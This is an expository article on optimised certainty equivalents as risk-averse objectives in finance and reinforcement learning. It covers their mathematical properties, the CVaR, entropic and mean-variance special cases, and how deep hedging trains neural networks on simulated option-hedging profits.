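# Optimised certainty equivalents as objectives for sequential decisions in finance and reinforcement learning

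## Why would a decision maker not simply maximise expected reward?

An optimised certainty equivalent (OCE) assigns a single value to an uncertain sum of money. It lets a decision maker prefer a steady result to a gamble with the same average. Ben-Tal and Teboulle introduced the criterion in 1986, and in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures* (2007) they connected it to the risk measures that had since become standard in mathematical finance. Researchers in finance now use OCEs to train neural networks that manage the risk of options and other derivatives. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, researchers use them in place of the usual objective, average reward.

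### A decision in many steps

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the common setting, in which a decision maker, or agent, observes the current state and takes an action. The environment, which is everything that turns actions into consequences, produces a new state and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The reward is a single number. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its total reward is the return. Murphy's definition also allows later rewards to be discounted, but when the episode has a known length, the return can be a plain sum.

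A bank that sells a call option on a stock gives the customer the right to buy the stock at a fixed price, say 100, thirty trading days later. If the stock is then at 120, the bank owes 20 per share, and if it is below 100, the bank owes nothing. Either way, the bank keeps the customer's premium. The bank can protect itself by holding some of the stock, because a rise in the price makes the option more expensive for the bank but also earns money on the shares. The right number of shares changes as the price moves, and each trade costs money.

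Here the state consists of the stock price, the days remaining and the bank's current holding. The action is the new holding. The daily reward is the gain or loss on the shares, less trading costs; the premium comes in on the first day and the option's payout goes out on the last. Added up, these rewards give the bank's terminal profit and loss:

return = premium − option payout + trading gains − trading costs

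Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018) study this problem in *Deep Hedging*, with a neural network as the policy. They contrast it with the textbook market, where trading is continuous and free. There, one strategy reproduces the option's payout exactly, so a bank that charges the fair price ends with a return of zero whatever the stock does, and its attitude to risk does not matter. With trading costs and a limited number of trading dates, an exact match is generally impossible. The return is then random under every policy, and the bank has to decide which random returns it prefers.

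### Two policies with the same mean

The usual choice in reinforcement learning is the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. Murphy quotes a strong version of this idea, the "reward hypothesis" that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some numerical reward.

Some invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose the bank collects a premium of 3 million, the stock price has no upward or downward trend, and trading is free for the moment. Under one policy the bank never trades. With probability 98% the option expires worthless and the bank keeps its 3 million. With probability 2% the stock soars, the bank pays out 100 million, and it ends 97 million down. Under the other policy it hedges every day and finishes with either nothing or 2 million, each with probability one half. The means are identical:

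0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 97 = 1 and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1

If the trading desk has 50 million of capital, the first policy has a one-in-fifty chance of losing all of it. A policy without that risk can have the same expected return.

When a stock's price has no trend, the expected gain on any shareholding is zero, so hedging changes the expected return only by adding trading costs. A bank that maximised expected return would therefore never hedge. If the price is expected to rise by more than the cost of trading, each additional share adds to the expected profit, and without a limit on positions the best holding is infinite. Buehler and colleagues construct such a market. They also expect the problem in practice, because selling options makes money on average in most market scenarios but risks drastic short-term losses.

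An objective that depends only on the mean is called risk-neutral. Mortensen and Talebi (2026) point out in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* that such an objective may be inadequate in medical treatment and transport as well as in finance.

Maximising the mean is still reasonable when an episode repeats many times and no single result matters much. A program learning a video game, for example, can lose thousands of games and start again. But the averaging argument requires the decision maker to stay in business. If the desk pays out its profits and sells fifty such options one after another, without hedging and with independent outcomes, it has about a 64% chance of losing its capital.

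Penalising large daily losses in the reward is not enough either. A bank that holds shares to hedge an option it has sold loses money on them whenever the stock falls, but the same fall makes the option less likely to pay out. The bank cares about the spread of its total gain or loss, and a penalty on daily losses would discourage a good hedge.

### Expected utility and the certainty equivalent

The oldest remedy is to maximise expected utility instead of expected money. A utility function assigns a value to each outcome, and the expected utility of a choice is the probability-weighted average of those values. A concave utility function produces risk aversion because it flattens as the amount of money grows, so a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it.

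The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses a case from Daniel Bernoulli's work of 1738 to show why a decision maker might not simply maximise expected reward. A lottery ticket gives a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of nothing. It makes sense for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for it, but not for a pauper. Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* allows exceptions to the pattern that a poorer man usually values the same gain more. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs another 2,000 to buy his freedom may well value that gain more than a poorer man would.

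Utility has no natural unit, which makes an expected utility of, say, 70.7 hard to use. The ordinary certainty equivalent converts it back into money. It is the sure amount whose utility equals the expected utility of the gamble:

C(X) = u⁻¹( E[u(X)] )

where X is the uncertain amount, u is the utility function and u⁻¹ is its inverse. Let u be the square root of total wealth, and take a pauper who owns nothing but the ticket. His expected utility is half the square root of 20,000, about 70.7, and the square of that is 5,000. He should happily exchange the ticket for 9,000 ducats. For someone who also owns 100,000 ducats, the certainty equivalent of ticket and savings together is about 109,772. The ticket is worth 9,772 to him, and he should keep it.

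Risk aversion changes people's decisions as well as how they evaluate them. Bäuerle and Rieder (2017), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time*, analyse a homeowner who receives offers one at a time and pays maintenance until she accepts one. They prove that a more risk-averse seller never waits longer to sell than a less risk-averse seller who has seen the same offers.

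For the bank a convenient choice is the exponential utility, u(x) = (1 − exp(−λx))/λ, where a larger λ means more aversion to risk. Its certainty equivalent is

C(X) = −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λX)]

With λ = 0.05 per million, the hedged position in the example is worth 0.975 million and the unhedged one is worth minus 24.5 million, so the bank should pay up to 24.5 million to get rid of the unhedged position, even though its mean is a profit. With λ = 0.01 per million, the unhedged position is worth only about minus 0.4 million. The hedged position still ranks higher, but the amount the bank should pay is far smaller, and the theory gives the bank no way to determine its own λ.

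Bäuerle and Rieder also approximate the certainty equivalent as the mean minus half the variance times a coefficient of risk aversion, −u″/u′, evaluated at the mean. For the exponential utility, that coefficient is λ. The approximation gives 0.975 for the hedged position, which is correct to three decimals. For the unhedged position it gives −3.9, far from the true −24.5, because variance poorly summarises a small chance of a huge loss.

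### Why the score should move with cash

A risk manager wants to read the score as an amount of capital. If a position scores minus 24.5 million, adding 24.5 million in cash should bring the score to zero. This works only if adding any amount of cash c raises the score by c, a property known as cash invariance (also translation invariance or cash-additivity).

The ordinary certainty equivalent is usually not cash-invariant. In the lottery example, 100,000 ducats of savings raised the certainty equivalent from 5,000 to 109,772. The increase exceeds the savings by 4,772 because a richer owner minds the ticket's risk less. This is reasonable for an individual but awkward for a trading desk, since the best hedge for an option could then depend on how large a premium the bank collected for it, or on profits from an unrelated trade. With a cash-invariant objective, the premium adds the same constant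 to every policy's score and does not change the policies' ranking.

The exponential utility is an exception. Adding c to X multiplies every exp(−λX) by exp(−λc), and the logarithm turns that factor into an addition of exactly c. Bäuerle and Rieder report that linear and exponential utilities are essentially the only ones for which the ordinary certainty equivalent is cash-invariant. A linear utility gives back the mean, so a bank that wants both caution and cash invariance would be limited to the exponential family. The OCE, which is defined by the best split between a sure amount of cash and the expected utility of the remainder, removes that restriction. Buehler and colleagues prove that it is cash-invariant, assuming only that the utility is concave and meets the usual regularity conditions.

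Cash invariance is one of the three axioms that define a convex risk measure. *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* (Föllmer and Schied, 2002) introduced these measures as an extension of the earlier "coherent" risk measures. A risk measure is the amount of cash a position needs before it becomes acceptable, so smaller is better, the opposite of the scores above. Monotonicity means that a position which pays at least as much as another in every scenario needs no more cash. Convexity means that a blend of two positions needs no more cash than the same blend of their separate requirements, so the bank never needs extra cash because it diversified. Cash invariance means that adding an amount c of cash to the position lowers the requirement by c.

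Convexity rules out some popular measures, including value-at-risk. Value-at-risk is the smallest loss that a bank exceeds with no more than some small probability, here 3%. The unhedged option loses 97 million with probability 2%, which is under the threshold, so value-at-risk does not reflect that loss. If the bank instead holds half of that position and half of another just like it on an independent stock, the chance that at least one of the two goes wrong is 3.96%. That is over the threshold, so diversifying raises the bank's value-at-risk to 47 million.

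Very different risk measures satisfy all three axioms, including minus the expected return and the loss in the worst possible scenario. The hedged and unhedged positions are equally good under the first measure, but need 0 and 97 million respectively under the second. The utility function in an OCE determines where a bank falls between such extremes.

### Improving a policy by gradient ascent

Once there is a score, the next step is to find a policy that does well on it. When the policy is a neural network, its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, the parameters θ, so the score becomes a function J(θ). The gradient of J lists how fast the score changes as each parameter increases slightly. Gradient ascent repeatedly computes the gradient and moves all the parameters a small step in its direction. In reinforcement learning this is called the policy gradient method. An exact gradient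 would require an average over every possible episode, so in practice a program estimates it from a random batch, such as a few hundred simulated price paths. It can do this by differentiating through the simulation or by weighting the log-probabilities of the actions by how well things turned out. Murphy notes that such methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy. No small change improves a locally optimal policy, but a quite different policy may be better.

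Replacing the mean with an OCE raises several questions, including how the split between cash and utility produces caution, which familiar risk measures are special cases of the OCE, and whether networks trained this way hedge well when trading is costly. Training may also need a differentiable simulator, which many environments do not provide. It is not immediately clear how much of the past a risk-averse policy must remember, whether standard reinforcement learning software can handle the objective, or how behaviour changes if the decision maker measures risk afresh at every step. A bank will also want to know whether it must retrain the network whenever its appetite for risk changes, and what happens when the real market differs from the simulated one.

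## What is an optimised certainty equivalent, and how does a concave utility make it risk-averse?

The optimised certainty equivalent (OCE) grew out of planning problems with random constraints, such as scheduling a factory's output before knowing the demand. Ben-Tal and Teboulle (1986), in *Expected Utility, Penalty Functions, and Duality in Stochastic Nonlinear Programming*, replaced the random part of such a problem with its certainty equivalent, which penalised plans that break the constraints on average. They also introduced a "new certainty equivalent", which became the OCE. In 2007 they proved that the negative of an OCE is a convex risk measure, and that one choice of utility gives conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes.

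### Splitting a gamble into cash and a remainder

For a random gain X and a utility function u, the definition is

OCE(X) = sup over b of { b + E[u(X − b)] }

Here "sup" (supremum) is the largest value that the expression in braces reaches or approaches as b runs through all numbers. *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Xu, Gao and He, 2023) interprets b as consumption. Someone who expects an uncertain income X can consume an amount b now, which leaves X − b for later. The amount consumed now counts at face value, the remainder counts at its expected utility, and the OCE is their total under the best choice of b.

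A negative b means paying money in now to improve the later result, much as a bank sets capital aside. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) works with losses and describes the optimised certainty equivalent as a fixed reserve plus a penalty on the difference between the loss and the reserve.

The utility function u must be concave and never decrease as the gain grows, with u(0) = 0 and slope 1 at zero. If the graph has a kink at zero, it is enough that 1 lies between the slopes on the two sides. A concave graph never rises above its tangent, and the tangent at zero is the line y = x, so u(x) ≤ x for every x. This means that a surplus counts for at most its face value and a shortfall for at least its face value.

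This asymmetry makes the OCE risk-averse. If X is a sure amount, the decision maker can take all of it as b, leave a remainder of zero and lose nothing. If X is random, no single b matches every outcome. Some outcomes leave a surplus, which u discounts, and others leave a shortfall, which u magnifies. Lowering b shrinks the shortfalls but enlarges the surpluses. The best b minimises the expected loss in value from both effects, and that minimum loss equals E[X] − OCE(X).

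### Finding the best split

Suppose that u has a derivative u′. Raising b by one small unit adds one unit of cash now and takes one unit from the remainder in every scenario. The loss of expected utility is E[u′(X − b)] per unit, so the derivative of the whole expression with respect to b is 1 − E[u′(X − b)]. Because u is concave, this derivative never increases as b grows, and any b at which it equals zero is a maximum:

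E[u′(X − b)] = 1

At the best split, a unit of money is worth as much later, on average, as it is now.

Arai, Asano and Nishide (2017), in *Optimal Initial Capital Induced by the Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, prove that for a bounded X such a b exists between the worst and the best outcome. If b equals the worst outcome, every remainder is zero or positive, where u has a slope of at most 1, so raising b cannot lower the objective. If b equals the best outcome, every remainder is zero or negative, where the slope is at least 1, so raising b cannot increase the objective. When u′ is continuous, the average slope equals 1 at some b in between. For utilities with kinks, Drapeau, Kupper and Papapantoleon (2012), in *A Fourier Approach to the Computation of CV@R and Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, replace the equation with two inequalities, which require the average right-hand slope to be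 at most 1 and the average left-hand slope to be at least 1. Several values of b may then be equally good.

The condition also makes an OCE easy to compute from simulated returns. In *Stochastic Root Finding for Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Hamm, Salfeld and Weber (2013) first search for the b at which the average slope is 1, then insert it into the definition and average again. A small error in b barely changes the result, because the expression is flat near its maximum. With exact expectations, a wrong b can only make the result too low.

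Ben-Tal and Teboulle's 2007 proofs assume that X is bounded, but the loss on a sold call option has no limit. Gupte, Prashanth and Bhat (2026), in *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples*, extend the theory to unbounded gains and losses, provided E[u(X − b)] is finite for every b. Some common combinations of utility and market model violate that condition.

### Where each property comes from

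Cash invariance needs no assumption about u. If someone adds a sure amount c to X, the definition becomes the largest value of b + E[u(X + c − b)]. Writing b = a + c turns this into

OCE(X + c) = c + sup over a of { a + E[u(X − a)] } = c + OCE(X)

The decision maker adds the extra cash to b and faces the same remainder as before, so the cash never enters the utility function.

The OCE is monotone because u never decreases. If Y pays at least as much as X in every scenario, then u(Y − b) is at least u(X − b) in every scenario and for every b. This inequality still holds after averaging over scenarios and maximising over b, so OCE(Y) ≥ OCE(X).

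Concavity of the OCE, which rewards diversification, uses the concavity of u. Take a blend of two positions, wX + (1 − w)Y, with w between 0 and 1. Choose any split b for X and any split a for Y, and give the blended position the cash amount wb + (1 − w)a. Its remainder is then w(X − b) + (1 − w)(Y − a). Because u is concave, the utility of this remainder is at least w·u(X − b) + (1 − w)·u(Y − a). Taking expectations, adding the cash and choosing the best b and a gives

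OCE(wX + (1 − w)Y) ≥ w·OCE(X) + (1 − w)·OCE(Y)

The OCE never exceeds the mean, and the proof uses only the inequality u(x) ≤ x. For every b,

b + E[u(X − b)] ≤ b + E[X − b] = E[X]

As Xu and colleagues note, Ben-Tal and Teboulle also proved the converse, that an OCE stays at or below the mean for every gamble only if u(x) ≤ x everywhere. If u(x) were greater than x at some point, then b = −x would give a sure payment of zero a score of u(x) − x, which is above its mean of zero.

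The normalisation u(0) = 0 ensures that a sure payment of zero scores zero. Some authors drop both this and the requirement that u have slope 1 at zero. As long as u has slope 1 somewhere, dropping them shifts every score by the same constant, so the ranking of gambles doesn't change.

### Four utilities applied to one gamble

Let X pay 10 with probability 0.8, 0 with probability 0.1 and −20 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 6 and its variance is 84.

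With u(t) = t, the cash variable b cancels, because b + E[X − b] = E[X]. The OCE is therefore the mean, 6, and every b is optimal. The risk aversion disappears because this utility neither discounts surpluses nor magnifies shortfalls.

CVaR at level α comes from u(t) = min(t/α, 0), which gives no credit for a surplus and multiplies each shortfall by 1/α. The slope is 1/α below zero and 0 above it, so the average slope at a given b is P(X < b)/α. It equals 1 when X has probability α of falling below b, which makes b the α-quantile of X. For a continuous distribution, inserting this b gives

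b + (1/α)·E[min(X − b, 0)] = b + E[X − b | X < b] = E[X | X < b]

This is the average of the worst α fraction of outcomes. At α = 20%, the worst fifth of the example is half −20 and half 0, so CVaR is −10. The definition gives the same value at b = 0, where it is 0 + 5 × 0.1 × (−20), and at b = 10, where it is 10 + 5 × (0.1 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−30)). Any b from 0 to 10 is optimal, because exactly 20% of the probability lies below every number between 0 and 10.

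For a continuous distribution, minus the optimal b is value-at-risk, so a single maximisation yields both the OCE and value-at-risk. The OCE is concave, but Arai and colleagues point out that the optimal b, used as a score itself, is not, so it shares value-at-risk's problem with diversification. Computing time is no reason to prefer value-at-risk, since CVaR at the 5% level took less than a hundredth of a second longer to compute in tests by Drapeau and colleagues on four distributions.

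The entropic measure comes from u(t) = (1 − exp(−λt))/λ, whose slope is exp(−λt). The condition for b becomes exp(λb)·E[exp(−λX)] = 1, or

b = −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λX)]

At this b the expected utility of the remainder is (1 − 1)/λ = 0, so the OCE is b itself. Arai and colleagues prove that, under their smoothness conditions, the exponential utility is the only one for which the optimal cash amount and the OCE always coincide. In the example with λ = 0.1,

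E[exp(−0.1X)] = 0.8 × e⁻¹ + 0.1 + 0.1 × e² ≈ 1.133

The logarithm of this is about 0.125, so both b and the OCE are about −1.25. The decision maker would pay 1.25 to get rid of a gamble with a mean of 6. The entropic formula needs the logarithm, which the list of utilities in *Deep Bellman Hedging* (Buehler, Murray and Wood, 2022) omits. Without it, a sure payment of zero would score −1/λ instead of zero, and adding cash would no longer raise the score by the amount added.

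With the utility u(t) = t − ct², the OCE is the mean minus c times the variance. The slope of u is 1 − 2ct, so the optimal b satisfies 1 − 2c(E[X] − b) = 1, which gives b = E[X]. The remainder X − b then has mean zero and expected utility −c·Var(X). In the example with c = 0.05, the optimal b is 6 and the OCE is 6 − 0.05 × 84 = 1.8.

The quadratic utility with c = 0.05 and the exponential utility with λ = 0.1 have the same value, slope and curvature at zero, so they give nearly the same score for small risks. The gap between 1.8 and −1.25 comes from the outcome of −20, which is far from zero. With b = 6, this outcome is a shortfall of 26, which has a utility of −59.8 under the quadratic and about −125 under the exponential.

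#### When more money lowers the score

The quadratic utility breaks one of the conditions on u because it rises only until t = 1/(2c), which is 10 in the example, and then falls. The monotonicity proof therefore fails, and the objective may not be monotone. If the outcome of 0 becomes 100 and nothing else changes, the mean rises from 6 to 16 and the variance from 84 to 864, so the score falls from 1.8 to −27.2. A policy trained on this objective could score higher by throwing away money in its best scenarios. Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, notes that a mean-variance criterion can even rank one position above another when its outcomes are worse with probability 1.

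The usual fix is to hold the utility constant after its peak, so u(t) = t − ct² up to t = 1/(2c) and u(t) = 1/(4c) beyond. The original gamble's score stays at 1.8, because its largest surplus at b = 6 is 4, which is below the peak. For the improved gamble, the optimal b is about 7.8 and the score rises to about 3.2.

Xu and colleagues list this truncated quadratic as the utility for mean minus variance, and so does *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025). The two match exactly only if no outcome exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2c). Otherwise the truncated version gives a higher score, and Gupte and colleagues give that version its own name, monotone mean-variance.

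#### Mixing the mean with CVaR

CVaR ignores everything above the quantile. If the outcome of 10 in the example became 1,000, CVaR at 20% would still be −10. Wang and colleagues recommend a less familiar member of the family that takes account of both the average and the tail. Its utility has a slope κ₁ between 0 and 1 for surpluses and a slope κ₂ greater than 1 for shortfalls. They prove that

OCE(X) = κ₁·E[X] + (1 − κ₁)·CVaR(X), at level α = (1 − κ₁)/(κ₂ − κ₁)

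With slopes of 0.5 and 3, the level is 0.5/2.5 = 20%. The example's score is then 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2, and any b from 0 to 10 is again optimal.

### A worst case over reweighted probabilities

An OCE also has a second formula, its dual representation, in which the utility function no longer appears directly. Let q be a non-negative weight for each scenario, with an average of 1. Multiplying the probability of every scenario by its weight gives a new probability distribution Q. Föllmer and Schied (2008), in *Convex and coherent risk measures*, state the result in the form

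OCE(X) = inf over Q of { E_Q[X] + E[g(q)] }, where g(y) = sup over t of { u(t) − yt }

Here "inf", for infimum, means the lowest value reached or approached. The first term is the expected gain under the new probabilities, Q. The second is a divergence, which measures how far Q is from the original distribution. The function g is never negative and g(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when the probabilities are unchanged. The formula can be read as an imaginary opponent choosing Q to minimise the sum of the two terms, lowering the expected gain only when the reduction outweighs the added divergence.

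The first half of the proof takes one line. By the definition of g, u(t) ≤ yt + g(y) for all t and y. Putting in t = X − b and y = q, taking expectations and adding b gives

b + E[u(X − b)] ≤ b + E[q(X − b)] + E[g(q)] = E_Q[X] + E[g(q)]

The b cancels because the weights average 1, so the value from any choice of b is at most the value from any choice of Q. The two values are equal when b is optimal and the weight is q = u′(X − b), because u(t) = yt + g(y) when y is the slope of u at t. The condition for the optimal b, E[u′(X − b)] = 1, also makes these weights average 1, so the worst-case probabilities add up to 1.

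For the entropic measure, the penalty is 1/λ times the relative entropy E[q log q], a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For CVaR, the penalty is zero if no weight exceeds 1/α and infinite otherwise. For the quadratic utility, the penalty is the variance of the weights divided by 4c. The table gives the worst case for the example under each utility.

| Measure | Probability of 10 | Probability of 0 | Probability of −20 | Mean under these | Penalty | OCE |
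|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 80% | 10% | 10% | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Mean-variance, c = 0.05 | 48% | 16% | 36% | −2.4 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Entropic, λ = 0.1 | 26% | 9% | 65% | −10.44 | 9.19 | −1.25 |
| CVaR at 20% | 0% | 50% | 50% | −10 | 0 | −10 |

The untruncated quadratic can give a very good outcome a negative weight, because its slope, 1 − 2ct, becomes negative for large surpluses. Increasing that outcome then lowers the score.

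Föllmer and Schied describe the alternative distributions as possible models of the world, which the decision maker takes less seriously the higher their penalties. Rearranging the formula shows that the expected gain under any alternative model is at least the OCE minus that model's penalty. For example, a policy whose CVaR at 20% is 3 million has an expected return of at least 3 million under every model that makes no scenario more than five times as likely as before. Risk aversion under one model is therefore equivalent to caution about whether that model is right. Rockafellar argues that distributionally robust optimisation, in which a decision maker plans for the worst distribution in a chosen set, is a branch of the theory of coherent risk measures.

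This protection covers only scenarios that the model can already produce, because reweighting changes their probabilities but cannot add new ones. If a market simulator never produces a crash, a crash still has probability zero after any reweighting, and a policy that scores well may be defenceless in a real one. Guarding against scenarios that the simulator lacks requires a different set of alternative models, as in robust training.

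### Choosing the utility

The choice of utility determines whether doubling a position doubles its score. This property is called positive homogeneity, and a convex risk measure that has it is coherent. Arai and colleagues cite Ben-Tal and Teboulle's theorem that, if u(t) < t everywhere except at zero, the OCE is positively homogeneous only when u consists of two straight lines that meet at zero. CVaR and its mixtures with the mean have this property, but the entropic measure does not.

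Föllmer and Schied give a practical argument in favour of coherent measures. Under a coherent measure, the risk of a whole bank is never more than the sum of the risks of its desks, so the bank can control its total risk by giving each desk a limit. Under the entropic measure, desk limits do not cap the total in this way. If two desks each hold the example gamble X on the same event, each needs 1.25 of capital at λ = 0.1, or 2.5 together. But the bank as a whole holds 2X, which requires about 17.3.

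In *Deep Bellman Hedging*, Buehler and colleagues argue instead that coherence is "not a particularly natural property", since risk usually grows faster than the size of a position. Large holdings are harder to sell, and large losses are harder to survive. The entropic measure reflects this by scoring a tenth of X at about 0.56, which makes it worth having, and all of X at −1.25. Homogeneous measures do not penalise size. The 80% CVaR of X is 5, so a thousand times X scores 5,000, and an optimiser that can scale the position will do so indefinitely. This is a serious objection to CVaR for a trading desk that chooses its own position sizes, unless trading costs or explicit limits restrain them. It matters much less when the task is to hedge a given option.

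The exponential utility can be too severe. In the Black–Scholes model, a standard model of stock prices, the logarithm z of the price has a normal distribution. Someone who has sold a share short owes its price S = exp(z) at the end, so the entropic measure involves E[exp(λS)]. The normal density falls roughly like exp(−z²), but exp(λS) = exp(λ exp(z)) grows much faster, so the expectation is infinite and the score is minus infinity for every positive λ. *Deep Bellman Hedging* warns of this for a short position that cannot be hedged.

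A sold call option has the same problem, because above the agreed price its payout rises one for one with the stock. If a bank sells a call, the score is minus infinity whether it holds half a share or nine tenths of a share against it throughout. The objective therefore cannot rank the two hedges, although the larger one is clearly better for large rises in the price. The problem is easy to miss in a simulation, because an average over finitely many price paths is always finite. But the estimate depends heavily on the few highest prices in the batch and does not settle as the batch grows.

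One solution is to keep the exponential shape for gains and soften it for losses. Buehler and colleagues list a "truncated entropy", which equals (1 − exp(−λx))/λ for gains and x − λx²/2 for losses. The two pieces have the same value, slope and curvature at zero. Because losses now count quadratically, the score of a short position in the Black–Scholes model is finite. Their list also includes a smooth utility under the name "Vicky":

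u(x) = (1 + λx − √(1 + λ²x²))/λ

The slope of the "Vicky" utility falls from nearly 2 for large losses to nearly 0 for large gains, so the worst case in the dual formula can at most double the probability of any scenario. Its score is therefore never lower than the average of the worse half of the outcomes. With λ = 0.1, the example gamble scores about 1.9 under the truncated entropy (at b = 5.2) and about 3.6 under "Vicky" (at b = 8.0), compared with −1.25 under the exponential utility. All three utilities have the same curvature at zero, so comparing them on small gambles would show hardly any difference.

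The utility's shape far from zero matters most when returns have heavy tails, meaning extreme outcomes are more common than under a normal distribution. Hamm and colleagues compared a normal distribution with a heavy-tailed Student t-distribution of the same mean and variance, using a utility in which losses count roughly to the fourth power. The OCE was −1.65 for the normal distribution and −5.93 for the Student t. Their utility has slope 4 at zero, which shifts both scores by the same constant and leaves the difference unchanged. A mean-variance objective would have scored the two identically. The search for b also performed badly on the Student t-distribution, and Hamm and colleagues recommend special sampling techniques to reduce the noise.

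Objectives that ignore part of the tail can lead to abrupt decisions. Farzaneh and Simeone used a radio transmitter that must aim its beam from an estimate of the receiver's direction that is wrong by 3 degrees to one side or the other. A policy based on value-at-risk at 30% aimed near the middle until the probability of one error reached 70%, then aimed fully to that side, because it ignored outcomes with a probability below 30%. The CVaR policy shifted gradually and continued to allow for the less likely error. In a more realistic city simulation, with a target of 0.25 for CVaR at the 20% level, the CVaR method met the target in all 500 trials and the value-at-risk method missed it in 53.4% of them. This comparison favours the CVaR method because the target was also defined by CVaR, but the jump in beam direction is a weakness of value-at-risk.

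Penalising large losses more heavily also makes an OCE harder to estimate from samples. For a utility whose slope never exceeds K, Gupte and colleagues prove that the average error of an OCE estimated from m independent samples is at most 39KT/√m, where T bounds the typical size of the outcomes. In the dual formula, K is also the largest factor by which the worst case can raise a scenario's probability. For CVaR, K is 1/α, which is 5 at the 20% level and 100 at the 1% level. Keeping the same error bound at the 1% level therefore takes 400 times as many samples as at the 20% level.

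## How does deep hedging optimise the certainty equivalent of total profit and loss?

Deep hedging trains neural networks to hedge options and other derivatives. The networks set the bank's holdings on each trading day, and training adjusts the networks to maximise the OCE of the terminal profit and loss over simulated price paths. Buehler and colleagues, two of them at JP Morgan, released the method in 2018 and published it in *Quantitative Finance* in 2019. At the time, trading desks usually took their hedges from models that left out trading costs and risk limits, and traders then corrected the results by judgement.

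### From holdings to profit and loss

Suppose a bank has sold a derivative that pays the customer Z on the last day. On each date k the bank chooses a holding δ_k at the price S_k and keeps it until the next date. The premium does not change the ranking of policies, so the formula for the terminal profit and loss can leave it out:

X = −Z + Σ δ_k (S_{k+1} − S_k) − Σ c_k(δ_k − δ_{k−1})

The first sum is the gain on the holdings. The second is the cost of changing them, where c_k can be a percentage of the value traded, a fixed fee per trade or something more complicated. The bank can hedge with other options as well as the stock, in which case δ_k is a list of holdings. Z can be the combined payout of a portfolio. The formula uses Z only on the last day, so the bank needs no model for valuing the derivative before then.

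Each date has its own neural network, which outputs the new holding. Its inputs are market information, such as prices, volatility or news, and the position from the previous date, which matters because the trading cost depends on how far the bank moves from it. To enforce position limits, the bank can add a function that maps any proposed holding to a permitted one. The networks in the experiments are small, with two hidden layers. With two hedging instruments, each network has more than 400 weights, which makes more than 12,000 over thirty trading days.

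### Training the cash variable with the network

Buehler and colleagues work with losses. They minimise the risk measure

ρ(X) = inf over w of { w + E[ℓ(−X − w)] }

where ℓ is an increasing, convex loss function. Putting ℓ(x) = −u(−x) and w = −b turns this into −OCE(X), so minimising their risk measure is the same as maximising the OCE.

Every policy has its own best b, which suggests a slow procedure: propose a set of network weights θ, search for the best b, score the policy, adjust the weights and search again. But the OCE is itself a maximum over b, and training maximises over θ. Two nested maximisations can be merged into one:

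J(θ, b) = b + E[u(X_θ − b)]

The cash variable b is a single number, trained together with the thousands of network weights. In the convention used here, the training loop is as follows.

```
initialise the network weights θ at random; set b = 0
repeat until the score on separate test paths stops improving:
    simulate N price paths
    for each path i:
        position = 0;  X_i = 0
        for each date k = 0, ..., n−1:
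            target   = network_k(market information, position)
            X_i      = X_i − cost_k(target − position)
            X_i      = X_i + target × (S_{k+1} − S_k)
            position = target
        X_i = X_i − payout of the derivative
    J = b + average over i of u(X_i − b)
    θ = θ + step size × (gradient of J with respect to θ)
    b = b + step size × (derivative of J with respect to b)
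```

The experiments use N = 256 and Adam, a refined version of gradient ascent. They also assume closing the final position is free, so the loop includes no cost for it.

The derivative with respect to b is 1 minus the average slope of u over the batch, so training moves b towards the best split, where that average is 1. The gradient with respect to the network weights is the batch average of the product of u′(X_i − b) and the gradient of X_i. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for differentiating neural networks, can compute the gradient of X_i because every step from the weights to the profit has a known derivative.

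The factors u′(X_i − b) are the worst-case weights from the dual formula, so each update improves the average profit under probabilities that give more weight to the bad paths. With CVaR at the 1% level, a path below b has weight 100 and every other path has weight 0. In a batch of 256, only two or three paths therefore affect the network. This makes training on extreme tails noisy even when the simulator can produce unlimited data.

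### Why not use the logarithm?

The entropic measure has an explicit formula, so a program could do without b and compute the score of a batch as

−(1/λ) log( average over i of exp(−λX_i) )

The average inside the logarithm is an unbiased estimate, meaning that its errors average out over many batches, but taking its logarithm introduces a bias. Because the logarithm is concave, the mean of the logarithms is below the logarithm of the mean (Jensen's inequality). The minus sign then makes the score too high on average.

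The unhedged option from the first section, with its 2% chance of a huge loss, has a true score of −24.5 million at λ = 0.05 per million. A batch of 32 outcomes has a 52% chance of containing no loss, in which case the formula gives +3 million, the full premium. The formula's average over all possible batches of 32 is about −15.2 million. With batches of 256, the average is about −23.3 million, which is closer but still too favourable.

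If b is instead fixed at −24.5 million, the average of b + u(X_i − b) has an expectation of exactly −24.5 million, whatever the batch size, although the average from a single batch is still noisy. Keeping b from one batch to the next removes the bias, because choosing the best b afresh for each batch would give the logarithmic formula again. CVaR estimates are biased in the same way if a program sorts each batch and averages its worst outcomes.

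For the exponential utility, Buehler and colleagues instead drop the logarithm and minimise E[exp(−λX)] directly. The logarithm is increasing, so both objectives have the same best policy, and a batch average estimates E[exp(−λX)] without bias. Other utilities generally do not allow this simplification.

The bias can also be negligible. *Bridging Stochastic Control and Deep Hedging* (Arzel and Lehdili, 2026) trains on the logarithm of a batch average, but it uses λ = 1 and a stock price of 1, so exp(−λX) varies little between paths. Even for an unhedged option in the paper's market, a batch of 1,000 paths would have a bias of only about 0.00001, compared with an option price of about 0.08.

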